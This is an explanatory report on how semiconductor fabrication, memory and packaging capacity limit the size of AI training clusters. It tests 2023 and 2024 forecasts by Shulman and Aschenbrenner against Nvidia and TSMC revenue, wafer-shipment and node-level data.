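# Chip Fabrication Capacity as a Limit on the Scale of AI Training

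## What has to be manufactured before an AI cluster can be built?

Developers train large AI models on accelerators, which are processors specialised for AI, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. They connect thousands of accelerators into a cluster, and a training run occupies all or part of it for weeks or months. A larger run usually needs a larger cluster. Almost all of these accelerators come from a handful of factories, most of them in East Asia, which also make chips for phones, PCs and games consoles. These factories' annual capacity may therefore limit how large training runs can become.

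Chip production may limit the size of AI training because companies can raise money in months, while chip factories take years to build. In 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that OpenAI had just announced a raise of $110 billion and Anthropic one of $30 billion. His guest, Dylan Patel, runs SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on this supply chain. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he estimated that a chip factory takes two to three years to build and a data centre less than one, with Amazon finishing some in as little as eight months. If orders grow faster than factory capacity, a developer may have the money for a cluster and still find no supplier able to deliver it.

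### From design to data centre

An accelerator begins as a design. Nvidia and AMD design accelerators for sale, while Google and Amazon design theirs mainly for their own data centres. Broadcom is Google's long-standing partner on the TPU, and Marvell and Alchip support Amazon's chip unit, according to *Methodology*, the technical notes to a dataset on chip components from the research institute Epoch AI.

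None of the four makes its own chips. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) is the foundry for the leading accelerators. Its factories, or fabs, start from wafers, which are blank silicon discs 300 mm across. The industry also measures factory output in wafers. Each wafer goes through thousands of steps in which machines add and remove material. To control where the material stays, the fab uses lithography, which means coating the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shining light at it through a mask that works as a stencil. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with EUV, and it makes so few that their supply separately limits chip production. Patel counts about 70 layers of lithography on a 3 nm wafer, of which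 about 20 need EUV.

"3 nm" is the name of a node, or generation of manufacturing process. TSMC's N7, N5, N3 and N2 nodes run from older to newer, and the numbers no longer correspond to any length on the chip. "Advanced logic" means processor chips made on the newest nodes, but analysts differ on which nodes to include. Epoch AI includes the 3 nm and 5 nm families, and puts what TSMC markets as 4 nm in the 5 nm family. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations use the 5 nm family, while Google's TPU v7 uses 3 nm.

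The memory comes from separate fabs. Computers and phones use DRAM as their working memory. Accelerators use a special form of it called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, and Philip Wong, its chief scientist, explain in *How We’ll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU* that an HBM unit is a stack of DRAM chips on top of a control chip, with vertical connections running through the silicon.

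Packaging connects the processor to its memory. In TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the processor and the HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them. A Hopper GPU has one processor die and six memory stacks on its interposer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. A fab therefore cannot send its surplus processors to an ordinary packaging plant.

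After packaging, contract manufacturers build the accelerators into servers and racks. The *Business* chapter of Nvidia's annual filing lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet as contractors for assembly and testing. The customer then installs the racks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Nvidia's large cloud customers needed about a month to bring its newest system, Vera Rubin, into production. The previous generation took twice as long.

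Because these steps happen in sequence, an accelerator uses factory capacity well before it ships. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the processor about 16 weeks before shipment and packages it about 8 weeks before. The memory must be ready when packaging starts, so it also has to be made at least 8 weeks before shipment. Accelerators shipped in 2025 therefore used wafers made from roughly September 2024 to August 2025.

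The figure for logic is uncertain. Epoch AI's *FAQ* for the same dataset gives 12 weeks, and its technical notes give 10, with a range of 8 to 14. The ten-week figure counts from the finished wafer, which probably explains part of the gap. It includes one to four weeks to test the wafer and cut it up, and about eight more for packaging, final assembly and testing. By any of the three figures, even a foundry with idle machines would need months to turn a new order into accelerators.

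### How many accelerators a wafer yields

A fab prints many copies of a chip, called dies, on each wafer and then cuts them apart. The number of dies per wafer depends mostly on their size, and accelerator dies are about as large as dies can be. The lithography machine exposes one rectangle at a time, at most 26 by 33 mm. Liu and Wong put the resulting "reticle limit" (a reticle is a mask) at about 800 mm². The die of Nvidia's H100, the main Hopper product, measures about 814 mm², according to youngju.dev (2026), a personal technical blog.

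Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 mm of a wafer is unusable. That leaves a disc with a radius *r* of 147 mm and an area of about 67,900 mm², enough for 83 dies of 814 mm² if they could fill it completely. Rectangles cannot fill a circle, and a common approximation subtracts the incomplete dies along the rim. With *A* for the area of one die:

dies per wafer ≈ πr²/A − 2πr/√(2A) ≈ 83 − 23 = 60

Some of the 60 will not work. The yield is the share that does, and in the simplest model defects fall at random across the wafer:

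yield ≈ e^(−defect density × die area)

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the value youngju.dev uses for illustration, about 44% of 814 mm² dies are good, which leaves 27 per wafer. The same wafer holds roughly 610 dies of 100 mm², about the size of a phone's main processor, and 90% of them, or about 550, are good. The accelerator die is eight times as large, but the wafer yields only about one-twentieth as many good dies, so converting phone chips into accelerators by area alone overestimates the number of accelerators.

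Real yields on large dies are probably higher than 44%. Designers include spare cores and switch off the faulty ones, so a defect does not always cost a die. Epoch AI works with 50 to 85% for advanced nodes, with large dies towards the bottom, and that range gives between 30 and 51 good H100 dies per wafer. Packaging then takes its own toll, because a failed package ruins the processor and the memory already attached to it. Epoch AI's conversion allows for both losses:

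logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

If 97% of packages succeed, a million H100s would need 20,000 to 34,000 wafers. Each Nvidia Blackwell accelerator joins two dies about the size of the H100's, so a million Blackwells would need about twice as many wafers.

The processor accounts for a small part of an AI chip's component cost. At Epoch AI's median price of $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer, a working H100 die costs between $340 and $580. Epoch AI estimates that the components of an H200, which pairs the same processor with more memory, cost about $3,480.

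### The binding input

No accelerator can ship without its processor, its memory and its packaging, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. The number that the industry can make is therefore the smallest of three quotients:

output = min(logic supply / logic per chip, packaging supply / packaging per chip, memory supply / memory per chip)

The binding input is the one with the smallest quotient. It runs out first and sets the total. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that accelerator designers can get 100,000 logic wafers a year, each with 25 good processors. They can also get 75,000 packaging wafers, each with room for 20 accelerators, and 8 million memory stacks. Each accelerator uses 8 stacks.

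| Case | Logic allows | Packaging allows | Memory allows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.5 million | 1.5 million | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| Twice the logic wafers | 5.0 million | 1.5 million | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| Twice the memory | 2.5 million | 1.5 million | 2.0 million | 1.5 million |
| Original supplies, 12 stacks per chip | 2.5 million | 1.5 million | 0.67 million | 0.67 million |

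Doubling the logic wafers adds no finished chips, and the extra processors would go into storage. Doubling the memory raises output only to 1.5 million chips, where packaging runs out, and leaves half of the new memory unused. In the last row, factory capacity is unchanged, but output falls by a third because each chip needs more memory. For example, Nvidia's H200 carries 141 GB of HBM and its later B300 carries 288 GB, so the same memory output equips about half as many B300s. Total computation doesn't necessarily fall, because each B300 does more work, so analysts often convert capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computation.

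"Supply" in the formula means what accelerator designers can get, which may be much less than what the world makes. HBM and CoWoS go almost entirely into AI chips, so designers who want more have to wait for new capacity. Advanced logic wafers also go into phones, PCs and networking equipment, so an accelerator designer can outbid other customers for existing capacity. Epoch AI therefore concludes that the main bottleneck was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025 and memory later in 2025. It considers logic a weaker constraint throughout, but expects it to tighten as AI takes a larger share of the advanced nodes. Its evidence is the share of each input that the four large designers consumed. This is a reasonable but indirect sign of scarcity, since the remainder, as Epoch AI notes, includes idle capacity, purchases by firms it does not track, and errors in its own estimates.

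The formula also works better over a year than over a week, because firms keep stocks. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held $8.8 billion of unfinished products, and Epoch AI assumes that about 30% of them were processors waiting for packaging and memory. A company can use such a stock to get through a short interruption in wafer supply, but not a long one, and a stock of processors does not help when memory is missing.

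Buyers try to protect themselves from shortages by reserving scarce inputs early. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity had reached $390 billion by late October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier, and that the company attributed most of the increase to multiyear memory contracts. These contracts secure Nvidia's share of existing memory supply, but they increase the total only if suppliers build more capacity, which takes two to three years.

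The rule applies to more than three inputs. A cluster also needs circuit boards, network switches, a building and electricity, and a shortage of any of these can leave finished accelerators unused. Dylan Patel argues that power and data centres have been the bottleneck at times but can be expanded faster than fabs, and he expects chips to become the bottleneck again as the decade goes on.

### What "$100 billion" refers to

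People use a figure such as $100 billion both for a cluster and for a training run, and the two differ by more than a factor of ten. The capital build is the full cost of buying and constructing the cluster: accelerators, servers, network, building and power equipment. The training-run cost is the share of that sum which falls on one run, given how long the run occupies the cluster:

training-run cost = capital build × (length of run / working life of the cluster)

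If a cluster costs $100 billion and its owner writes it off over five years, a training run that occupies all of it for four months uses 4 of its 60 months. The run's share of the cost is $6.7 billion, before electricity, staff and other running costs. The five-year life is disputed. Patel uses it to calculate the hourly cost of an H100, but he also cites the investor Michael Burry's estimate of three years or less, which would raise the run's share to $11 billion or more. The share would be lower if older chips stayed in demand for more than five years.

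Rental prices give a rough check. Builders often state a cluster's size by the power it draws, and Patel puts a gigawatt of capacity at about $50 billion, so $100 billion buys about two gigawatts. The interview gives $10 billion to $13 billion as the price of renting one gigawatt for a year, so renting two gigawatts for four months would cost between $6.7 billion and $8.7 billion. That is a little above the write-off alone, as expected, because the rent also has to cover the owner's running costs and profit.

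A training run that itself cost $100 billion, with the same five-year cluster life and four-month training time, would need a cluster worth $1.5 trillion, or about 30 gigawatts. The supply chain would have to deliver the equivalent of fifteen $100 billion clusters.

Only part of the money spent on an AI cluster pays for what the fabs make. Epoch AI estimates that the chip components of all four large designers cost roughly $53 billion in 2025. That figure excludes racks, networking, buildings and power, as well as the designers' margins. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, so about a quarter of what its customers paid covered the cost of production.

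The capital build is what matters for the limits of chip supply. Fabs have to deliver every accelerator in the cluster before a training run can use all of it, even if the run takes up only four months of the cluster's life and the owner spends the rest training other models or serving customers.

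## Why did existing factories look sufficient in 2023, and what do revenues show since?

In the spring of 2023, estimates of the cost of training GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, ranged from $50 million to $100 million. Whether developers could spend a thousand times as much on a training run depended partly on whether factories could make enough chips. Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in a June 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, that the existing factories were enough. He based his argument almost entirely on the annual revenues of Nvidia and TSMC.

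### Shulman's argument

Dwarkesh Patel had asked how developers could build models 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than GPT-4 without spending trillions of dollars. Shulman began with funding, which he expected companies to commit one step at a time, taking the next step if the last had paid off. Large technology companies had research budgets of tens of billions of dollars a year, so $100 billion equaled several years of such a budget. If this led to AI that could do all human work, it would take over jobs that pay $50 trillion to $70 trillion a year.

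His argument about chip supply went as follows:

1. Nvidia had annual revenue of $25 billion, and TSMC of more than $50 billion.
2. In 2021, Nvidia's orders brought in perhaps 7.5% of TSMC's revenue, and in any case less than 10%.
3. Most of those orders had nothing to do with AI. Nvidia had a large gaming business, and some of its data-centre GPUs processed video.
4. Fabs could therefore increase the output of AI chips by "more than an order of magnitude" if they made them in place of other products.
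5. Developers could also train on AI chips that cloud companies already owned.
6. Redirected fabs and existing chips would together be enough for a $10 billion training run, and better chips, such as Nvidia's new H100, would take the industry to $100 billion.

Shulman accepted that $100 billion would use a significant fraction of existing fab capacity. A trillion-dollar run would need new fabs, which take a long time to build, although he thought very high chip prices would speed up construction.

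He also pointed out that an industry can redirect resources only once, whether they are researchers, the economy's investment or fabs. If AI chips take a share *s* of the suitable fab capacity, redirecting the rest can multiply their output by at most 1/*s*, which is 20 when the share is 5% and 2 when it is half. After that, output can grow only as fast as companies build fabs and improve chips. Shulman therefore thought advanced AI was most likely to arrive within about ten years. If the rapid expansion did not produce it, progress would slow towards the pace of general economic growth.

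The sixth step is the weakest, because a better chip does more work per wafer but does not by itself let a fab absorb ten times as much spending. The argument hardly depends on this step, though. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $15.0 billion in the year to January 2023. Ten times that is $150 billion of hardware a year, enough for a $100 billion capital build if a single buyer could get most of it.

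A training run that cost $100 billion would need a $1.5 trillion cluster, which by Shulman's own account would require new fabs. He spoke of training runs throughout, but he compared their cost with yearly hardware sales, and that comparison works only for the cost of building the cluster.

### Were his figures right?

His figure for Nvidia was close. The company reported revenue of $26.9 billion for the fiscal year ending in January 2022 and $27.0 billion for the next. TSMC's revenue was $56.8 billion in 2021 and $75.9 billion in 2022, so "over 50 billion" was correct but well below the latest annual figure. The higher figure would have strengthened his argument, because a larger TSMC has more capacity to redirect.

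TSMC does not name its customers, so Nvidia's share of its revenue is harder to check. An explainer in the newsletter TechSoda on TSMC's 2024 annual report lists the shares of the largest customers. In 2022, the largest accounted for 23% of revenue and the second-largest for less than 10%. The author takes the largest to be Apple. If that is right, Nvidia's share was still below 10% in 2022, which fits Shulman's estimate for 2021.

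The claim that most of Nvidia's orders were not for AI has weaker support. In the year to January 2022, Nvidia did earn more from gaming ($12.5 billion) than from data centres ($10.6 billion). But Samsung, not TSMC, made the gaming GPUs that Nvidia launched in 2020, so AI chips probably made up a larger share of Nvidia's orders at TSMC than of its sales.

This matters for the claim of a tenfold increase. Only about half of TSMC's 2021 revenue came from N7 and newer nodes, and the older production lines cannot make competitive accelerators. With revenue as a stand-in for capacity:

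room to grow ≈ revenue share of suitable nodes / revenue share of AI chips

If all of Nvidia's 7.5% of TSMC's revenue had come from AI chips, the factor would be 50 / 7.5, or about 7. If half did, it would be about 13. The factor exceeds ten only if all AI chips, including Google's TPUs and AMD's accelerators, brought in less than 5% of TSMC's revenue. A factor of ten was therefore plausible in 2021, but with little margin.

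Shulman's estimate also left out memory and packaging, where there was much less capacity to redirect.

### Aschenbrenner's version

A year later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument with wafers in place of revenues. It appears in a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* called *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. He put TSMC's monthly capacity at 150,000 wafers on 5 nm, 100,000 on 3 nm (a level it was still building up to) and another 150,000 or so on 7 nm. He expected the industry to ship the equivalent of 5 million to 10 million H100s in 2024, at about 35 per wafer:

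capacity ≈ 400,000 × 12 = 4.8 million wafers a year

AI chips ≈ 5 to 10 million / 35 ≈ 140,000 to 290,000 wafers a year

AI's share ≈ 3 to 6%, or 5 to 10% without the 7 nm wafers

This method is better than Shulman's because it leaves out TSMC's older nodes and isn't affected by the difference between a chip's price and the capacity it uses. The inputs are rough, but 35 chips per wafer is within the range of 30 to 51 implied by Epoch AI's yields.

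Aschenbrenner then extended the trend, expecting AI chips to take about 25% of TSMC's leading-edge wafers in 2026 and about 100% in 2028, and to need four times the 2024 capacity by 2030. He expected annual investment in AI to rise over the same period from about $150 billion to $8 trillion. On this path, the one-time gain that Shulman described would run out around 2028. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used about 12% of advanced logic capacity (3 nm and 5 nm) in 2025, which is close to Aschenbrenner's projection so far.

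He estimated that a trillion-dollar cluster would need about 100 million H100-equivalents. At 35 chips per wafer, that is 2.9 million wafers, or nearly everything TSMC could make in a year on its 5 nm and 3 nm processes. He noted that TSMC could never give all of its capacity to AI, and that one cluster would not get all the AI chips.

Unlike Shulman, Aschenbrenner discussed memory and packaging. He expected them to limit accelerator output in the near term because there was less existing capacity for them, but he thought suppliers could expand that capacity comparatively easily.

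He considered electricity a tighter limit than chips over the longer term, and credited part of the reasoning to Shulman. Phones accounted for almost half of the demand for leading-edge chips. A phone's processor is idle most of the day, while an accelerator made from the same area of silicon runs near full power around the clock. Redirecting wafers from phones to AI therefore increases electricity demand long before the fabs run out of capacity.

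Aschenbrenner's forecasts of spending have held up well. He says that in 2024 stock analysts expected Nvidia to take in $120 billion to $130 billion in 2025, while he expected more than $200 billion. Nvidia's revenue for the year to January 2026 was $215.9 billion. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the essay's dated predictions on a personal blog, Dubach also finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

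He wrote that TSMC had roughly doubled in five years and would have to expand at least twice as fast to meet AI demand. In a footnote, he says he measured the doubling by revenue, a proxy that later data contradict. TSMC's wafer shipments grew far more slowly.

### The revenue record

The table shows both companies' reported revenue in billions of dollars. Each Nvidia year ends in late January of the next calendar year, so its "2025" runs from February 2025 to January 2026. In the last row, Nvidia's quarter ends on 25 October and TSMC's on 30 September.

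| Period | Nvidia total | Nvidia data centre | Nvidia gaming | TSMC total | TSMC: high-performance computing | TSMC: phones | Nvidia's share of TSMC's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 26.9 | 10.6 | 12.5 | 56.8 | 37% | 44% | about 7.5% (Shulman) |
| 2022 | 27.0 | 15.0 | 9.1 | 75.9 | 41% | 39% | under 10% |
| 2023 | 60.9 | 47.5 | 10.4 | 69.3 | 43% | 38% | 11% |
| 2024 | 130.5 | 115.2 | 11.4 | 90.1 | 51% | 35% | 12% |
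| 2025 | 215.9 | 193.7 | 16.0 | 122.4 | 58% | 29% | 19% |
| Latest quarter, 2026 | 115.8 | 107.6 | 8.2 (all other sales) | 46.7 | 68% | 21% | not published |

The last column depends on identifying customers that TSMC does not name. TSMC lists a "Customer A", whose share of revenue rose from 12% in 2024 to 19% in 2025, and a "Customer B", whose share fell from 22% to 17%. Taiwan News takes Customer A to be Nvidia because Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, had said that his company was now TSMC's largest customer (article reposted on SemiWiki by user nl, 2026). The shares for 2022 and 2023 rely on TechSoda's guesses about the names.

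The last row also uses a broader category for Nvidia's gaming revenue. Nvidia (2025) reported gaming revenue of $4.3 billion for the quarter to October 2025. A year later, Tom's Hardware reports $8.2 billion for a category called Edge Computing, up 42%. That growth rate implies $5.8 billion a year earlier, which equals all of Nvidia's revenue outside data centres at the time. The broader category therefore accounts for about $1.5 billion of the $3.9 billion rise.

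Nvidia's data-centre business now takes in more than $100 billion a quarter. Shulman had discussed $100 billion as the most that existing factories could support for a single project, whereas Nvidia's sales go to many buyers. The largest cloud companies paid $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion quarterly total, and smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses paid the remaining $47.5 billion.

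### What a dollar of revenue measures

From 2021 to 2025, Nvidia's revenue rose eightfold while TSMC's slightly more than doubled. Neither increase measures chip production. In 2023, for example, Nvidia's revenue rose by 126%, but TSMC shipped 21% fewer wafers than the year before, as makers of phones and PCs worked through unsold stock.

Most of what customers pay Nvidia does not go to fabs. In 2025, Nvidia paid TSMC about $23 billion, or 11 cents for each dollar of Nvidia's sales, and that included packaging as well as processors. Around 70 cents or more was gross margin. The rest paid for memory, circuit boards, assembly and the other parts of the racks and networks that Nvidia sells. The analyst Sravan Kundojjala calculates that TSMC accounted for 33% of Nvidia's cost of goods in 2024 and 37% in 2025 (reposted by the account AI Gossip, 2026).

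Nvidia's payments to TSMC are a better guide to its use of fabs than its own sales. They roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025, from about $7.6 billion to $23 billion, while Nvidia's revenue grew by a factor of 3.5. Higher margins therefore cannot explain most of Nvidia's revenue growth. The comparison is approximate because TSMC bills for chips months before Nvidia sells them, so each year's payments partly cover the next year's larger sales.

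Price may account for more of Nvidia's revenue growth from now on. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, because its components have become more expensive and it is honouring prices it had already agreed. It plans new prices for the following fiscal year, which would increase its revenue without any extra wafers.

TSMC's categories are too broad to isolate AI. Its high-performance computing category includes accelerators, but also PCs, tablets, game consoles, ordinary servers and mobile base stations. If a fab switched from making console processors to making accelerators, the category's share might hardly change.

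A share of revenue can also be mistaken for a share of capacity. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* states that Nvidia earned $100 billion in 2025 with only 20% of TSMC's capacity. That 20% is close to Nvidia's 19% share of TSMC's revenue. Nvidia's share of all TSMC wafers must be much smaller, because a wafer on a new node sells for several times as much as one on an old node.

### More wafers, or more money per wafer?

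TSMC publishes how many wafers it ships, in units of 300 mm wafers and across all its nodes. TSMC's *Operating Results Review* for the end of 2025 gives 12.91 million for 2024 and 15.02 million for 2025. Its annual reports give the earlier years, so its growth can be split into volume and revenue per wafer:

| Year | Wafers shipped (millions) | Revenue ($ billions) | Revenue per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
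| 2021 | 14.2 | 56.8 | $4,000 |
| 2022 | 15.3 | 75.9 | $5,000 |
| 2023 | 12.0 | 69.3 | $5,800 |
| 2024 | 12.9 | 90.1 | $7,000 |
| 2025 | 15.0 | 122.4 | $8,100 |

From 2023 to 2025, revenue grew by a factor of 1.77:

1.77 (revenue) ≈ 1.25 (wafers) × 1.41 (revenue per wafer)

On a logarithmic scale, which treats the two factors evenly, additional wafers account for about 40% of the revenue growth and higher revenue per wafer for about 60%. The two contributed almost equally from 2024 to 2025, when the number of wafers rose 16% and revenue per wafer rose 17%.

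Measuring from 2023 overstates how much of TSMC's revenue growth came from selling more wafers, because 2023 was a slump. TSMC shipped slightly fewer wafers in 2025 than in 2022, so all of its revenue growth over those three years came from earning more per wafer. This also weakens Aschenbrenner's use of revenue to measure expansion, since TSMC's revenue more than doubled between 2021 and 2025 while its shipments rose by 6%. Shipments are not the same as capacity either, and a total across all nodes hides the growth of the newest ones. Even so, a doubling of revenue is not evidence that TSMC can double its wafer output in five years.

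Revenue per wafer can rise because TSMC charges more for the same product, or because expensive products make up more of its sales. The second effect can be large. Suppose a foundry sells 25 wafers on a 5 nm node at $17,500 each, Epoch AI's median price, and 75 older wafers at a hypothetical $4,000 each. Its average revenue per wafer is $7,375. If it then sells 35 of the expensive wafers and 65 of the cheap ones, the average rises 18% to $8,725, even though both prices and the total number of wafers stay the same. TSMC's revenue per wafer rose by about as much in 2025.

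TSMC's products did change in this direction. According to TSMC, its 3 nm node brought in 18% of wafer revenue in 2024 and 23% in the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC, 2025). A year later, 3 nm and the new 2 nm node together brought in 41%, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). CoWoS packaging also raises the average, because it adds to TSMC's revenue but not to the number of wafers shipped.

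Some evidence also points to higher prices. *Chip manufacturing*, from the German technology site heise, interprets TSMC's results for late 2025 as a sign that chip prices were rising. Revenue per chip alone does not show this, for the reason just given, but TSMC's gross margin supports it. The margin rose from 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025 to 66.4% a year later, even though a new node usually lowers it at first. Focus Taiwan attributes a small fall from the previous quarter to the start of 2 nm production. To raise its margin by seven points over the year despite this, TSMC must have charged more for comparable wafers, cut its costs or kept its machines busier, but its published figures do not separate these effects.

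### How much of the growth was redirecting?

Shulman expected AI chips to displace other products. TSMC's other customers bought more in dollars by 2025, whereas they should have bought less if displacement had been the main source of growth. TSMC's revenue from phone chips rose from about $26 billion in 2023 to $35 billion in 2025. Customer B, presumably Apple, paid 3% more in Taiwan dollars in 2025 than in 2024. Payments from all customers other than Nvidia rose by about $37 billion from 2023 to 2025, more than twice Nvidia's increase of $16 billion.

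Payments can rise while wafer shipments fall, so the volumes need checking too. At $17,500 per wafer, Nvidia's additional $16 billion would have bought about 0.9 million wafers, or fewer because some of the money paid for packaging. TSMC's total shipments rose by 3 million wafers over the same two years. It could therefore meet Nvidia's demand without making fewer wafers for its other customers overall, mainly because it was recovering from the slump. In 2025 it had capacity for more than 17 million wafers and shipped 15 million, although the unused capacity was probably on older nodes that accelerators don't use.

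New production lines helped too. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, TSMC invested $150 billion over five years, which paid for the entire 5 nm and 3 nm nodes, among other things. When Shulman spoke, 3 nm production had barely begun. The new lines may also have allowed some redirecting of older ones. As designers of phone chips moved their best products to 3 nm, they would have freed capacity on 5 nm lines, and Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use the 5 nm family. This redirecting would still have depended on TSMC building new lines for the phone chips.

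Redirecting capacity from other products, as Shulman proposed, probably explains only a small part of the growth until 2025. He was right that the industry could supply $100 billion of AI hardware, but most of the chips came from refilled and newly built lines. Much of the capacity he proposed to redirect was still making other products.

In 2026, phones stopped sharing in the growth. In the third quarter of 2025, when TSMC's revenue was $33.1 billion, high-performance computing made up 57% of it and phones 30%, as Tom's Hardware reported. With the shares for the same quarter of 2026, the dollar amounts are:

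| Third quarter | High-performance computing | Phones | All other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $18.9 billion | $9.9 billion | $4.3 billion | $33.1 billion |
| 2026 | $31.8 billion | $9.8 billion | $5.1 billion | $46.7 billion |

High-performance computing accounted for about 95% of the increase in TSMC's revenue, while revenue from phones fell slightly from a year earlier. TSMC probably made fewer wafers for phones, since its revenue per wafer was probably still rising.

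AI customers may have outbid phone makers for these wafers. *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage*, an article in the newsletter Culpium that draws on supply-chain sources, describes Apple as having to compete for production it could once take for granted. But phone makers may also have wanted fewer chips. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC predicted that phone sales would fall in 2026 because memory had become scarce and expensive. If phone makers gave up wafers because they couldn't get enough memory, AI customers took over capacity that would otherwise have stood idle.

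## How much advanced fabrication capacity exists, and how much does AI use?

TSMC publishes its total wafer shipments but doesn't break them down by node. It shipped 4.476 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026), and roughly 70% of them were on N7 and older nodes, which the leading accelerators do not use. Analysts therefore use TSMC's revenue, which the company does report by node, to estimate how many wafers could have become AI chips.

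### From revenue to wafers

The method divides a node's revenue by the price of a wafer and then allows for other manufacturers:

TSMC's wafers = TSMC's revenue from the node / price per wafer

world supply = TSMC's wafers / TSMC's share of world supply

For N3 in the third quarter of 2026, the calculation starts from TSMC's total revenue of $46.7 billion. N3 brought in 33% of wafer revenue. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* specifies that every node's share is measured this way. Total revenue also includes packaging, masks and other services, so applying the node shares to it, as press reports sometimes do, overstates the number of wafers by about 15%.

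Older figures show how large the correction should be. Epoch AI puts TSMC's N3 revenue at $6.64 billion for the third quarter of 2025, and TSMC reported that N3 made up 23% of wafer revenue. Wafer revenue was therefore about $28.9 billion, or 87% of the $33.1 billion total. The same calculation for the following quarter, with the node shares in TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), gives 85%. If the proportion was still 87% a year later:

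wafer revenue ≈ 0.87 × $46.7 billion ≈ $40.6 billion

N3 revenue ≈ 0.33 × $40.6 billion ≈ $13.4 billion

The price of a wafer is harder to determine, because TSMC negotiates it privately with each customer. *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025), a trade-press summary by the market-research firm TrendForce, cites an EE Times figure of around $20,000 for an N3 wafer and a figure of $25,000 to $27,000 from supply-chain sources quoted by Investor.com. Epoch AI uses a median of $20,000, with a range of $17,000 to $22,000.

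| Price per N3 wafer | Wafers in the quarter | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 670,000 | 224,000 |
| $27,000 | 497,000 | 166,000 |

Published estimates of N3 capacity offer a check. Most come from Asian trade press reports that cite unnamed supply-chain sources, including TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) and TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026). Global Semi Research's *Decoding TSMC's Advanced Process Roadmap* (2026), from a newsletter that sells subscriptions, relies on an expert interview. SemiAnalysis sells its own wafer counts, some of which Epoch AI reproduces.

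| Period | N3 wafers a month | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 128,000 shipped | SemiAnalysis |
| End of 2025 | over 150,000 | Global Semi Research |
| First half of 2026 | nearly 150,000 | TrendForce |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 160,000–175,000 | TechNode |
| Early fourth quarter of 2026 | 180,000 (expected) | TrendForce |
| End of 2026 | 180,000–200,000, possibly 220,000 (expected) | Global Semi Research |

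Capacity in the third quarter was therefore probably between 150,000 and 180,000 wafers a month. The higher price fits this range, but the lower price would require about a quarter more wafers than the top of it. The lower price is even less plausible because wafers take months to process, so third-quarter sales came largely from wafers that TSMC started in the spring, when it had less capacity. At 150,000 to 180,000 wafers a month, the average price would be about $25,000 to $30,000 per wafer.

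The price of an N3 wafer was closer to $20,000 in 2025. Dividing Epoch AI's figure for N3 revenue by SemiAnalysis's count of 1.185 million N3 wafers that year gives about $21,600 per wafer. Two changes could explain the rise since then. N3P, a newer version of the process, cost 20% more than the earlier N3E, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Raising N3P Prices 20% Ahead of 2nm Era* (2025), and several of the AI chips that entered production in 2026 use N3P. TechNode also reported in June that TSMC planned to raise N3 prices by up to 15% in the second half of 2026.

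The change from the second to the third quarter is consistent with such an increase. N3's share of wafer revenue rose from 30% to 33% while total revenue rose 16%, so N3 revenue rose by about 28%. TSMC's total wafer shipments rose by about 10%. If N3 shipments grew at the same rate, the average N3 price rose by about 16%. This is weak evidence, because TSMC rounds the node shares to whole percentages and N3 shipments may have grown faster than the total.

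Assuming a price of $20,000 per wafer instead of $27,000 raises the estimated number of wafers by 35%. Applying the 2025 price to 2026 revenue therefore probably overstates TSMC's output by tens of thousands of wafers a month.

### Capacity by node in late 2026

The same calculation works for the neighbouring nodes. Focus Taiwan reports third-quarter shares of 8% for N2, 33% for N3, 28% for N5 and 10% for N7. The N2 price below is $30,000, which both of TrendForce's sources give as a rough figure. The N5 range covers Epoch AI's prices for 5 nm and 4 nm wafers.

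| Node | Revenue in the quarter | Price per wafer | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | $3.3 billion | $30,000 | 36,000 |
| N3 | $13.4 billion | $20,000–27,000 | 166,000–224,000 |
| N5 (including 4 nm) | $11.4 billion | $16,000–20,000 | 190,000–237,000 |
| Total | $28.0 billion | | 392,000–497,000 |

The true total is probably in the lower half of the range, given the evidence on N3 prices. Even at the top of the range, these three nodes would be only a third of the wafers TSMC shipped in the quarter, although they brought in 69% of its wafer revenue.

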